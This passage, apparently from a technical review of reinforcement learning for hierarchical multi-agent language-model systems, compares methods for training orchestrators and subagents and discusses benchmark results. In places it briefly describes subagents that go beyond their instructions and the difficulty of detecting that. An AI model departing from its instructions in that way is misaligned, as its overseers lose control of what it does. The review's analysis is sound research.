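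The single-agent result in *Multi²* also looks weak next to Peng and colleagues' result. Their single agent, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained by GRPO, reached 71.1% on ALFWorld. Park and Kwon's single agent in *Multi²* used a Qwen2.5 model twice as large and reached only 7.5% on familiar tasks. Test conditions differed, but the gap is too wide for Park and Kwon's single agent to be a good guide to what flat training can achieve.

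HiPER also avoided both trivial solutions found in option-critic. It switched subgoals often early in training and later kept each one for several turns. One likely reason is that a language model associates "find the cup" with suitable actions before training begins, whereas an option in option-critic starts with no meaning.

*HiMAC* (2026) separates the planner's credit from the executor's by choosing which attempts to compare. To train the planner, it samples several plans, has the current executor try each one, and compares the results. To train the executor, it fixes one plan and compares several attempts to carry it out. Unlike M-GRPO, it never compares executor attempts made under different plans. The executor's reward is still the result of the whole attempt, so an attempt that departs from the plan and succeeds counts as good execution.

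### Training only the orchestrator

Developers can postpone the choice by training only the orchestrator and freezing the subagents. The orchestrator learns from the task result, and the subagents need no reward. A frozen subagent also responds to a given instruction the same way throughout training, apart from random variation, so the orchestrator can learn which instructions work without adjusting to a changing worker.

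*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which a supervisor and its subagents start from the same model, and each subagent handles one category of clinical evidence. In the main experiments, GRPO trains only the supervisor, using a mixture of rewards for its reasoning process and its final result. The mixture therefore does not affect what the subagents try to do.

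The drawback is that frozen subagents cannot improve. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the team with a frozen subagent did worse on all three benchmarks than the team in which both agents kept learning. A frozen subagent also keeps whatever habits it learned in earlier training, which in these experiments included a first stage of reinforcement learning on easier questions. If it tends to go beyond its instructions, it will continue to do so, and the orchestrator can only learn to word those instructions differently.

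### Inferring the wider aim

A language model can often infer the purpose of an instruction without being rewarded for serving that purpose. An instruction in ordinary language usually reveals more about the task than HIRO's position subgoals, which reveal little, and a better instruction may reveal even more.

Hong and colleagues give the example of a user who asked where the kind of fish in *Finding Nemo* had been found as a non-native species before 2020, according to the US Geological Survey. The user was researching pets that became invasive after their owners released them. Before training, the main agent's instruction didn't mention the released pets, and the system gave the wrong answer. After training, the instruction mentioned them, along with the film, the data source and the date, and the answer was correct. A subagent that reads the second instruction can reconstruct most of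 the user's question.

In SHARP's published examples, the subagents' reports end with a passage on what their findings mean for the main task. The prompt may have asked for this passage, but a subagent needs some idea of the main task to write it.

This weakens one argument for sharing the task reward. If a subagent can work out what its findings are for, it may fill in useful details without being trained on the final result. The same ability makes withholding the task reward less effective at keeping the worker to its instruction. An untrained worker in HIRO has no tendency to walk to the target, whereas a language model may already have learned to help with what it thinks the user wants. Training on a goal reward can reduce this tendency only if the judge or program that scores the subtask can detect when the worker departs from its instruction.

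None of the four main studies reports how faithfully subagents follow their instructions separately from how well the team performs. M-GRPO's judge comes closest, but Hong and colleagues use its scores for training and do not report them separately. SHARP's counts of useful and harmful subagents depend entirely on the final answer. Peng and colleagues show sample subgoals and how often the model switches between them, but not how often its actions serve them.

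Park and Kwon sorted failed ALFWorld attempts by cause. They attributed 2 of 54 failures on familiar tasks and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones to poor subgoals, and most of the rest to the executor. This separates poor subgoals from poor execution better than a success rate does. But the sorting covers only failed attempts, and it does not distinguish an executor that could not complete its subgoal from one that pursued something else.
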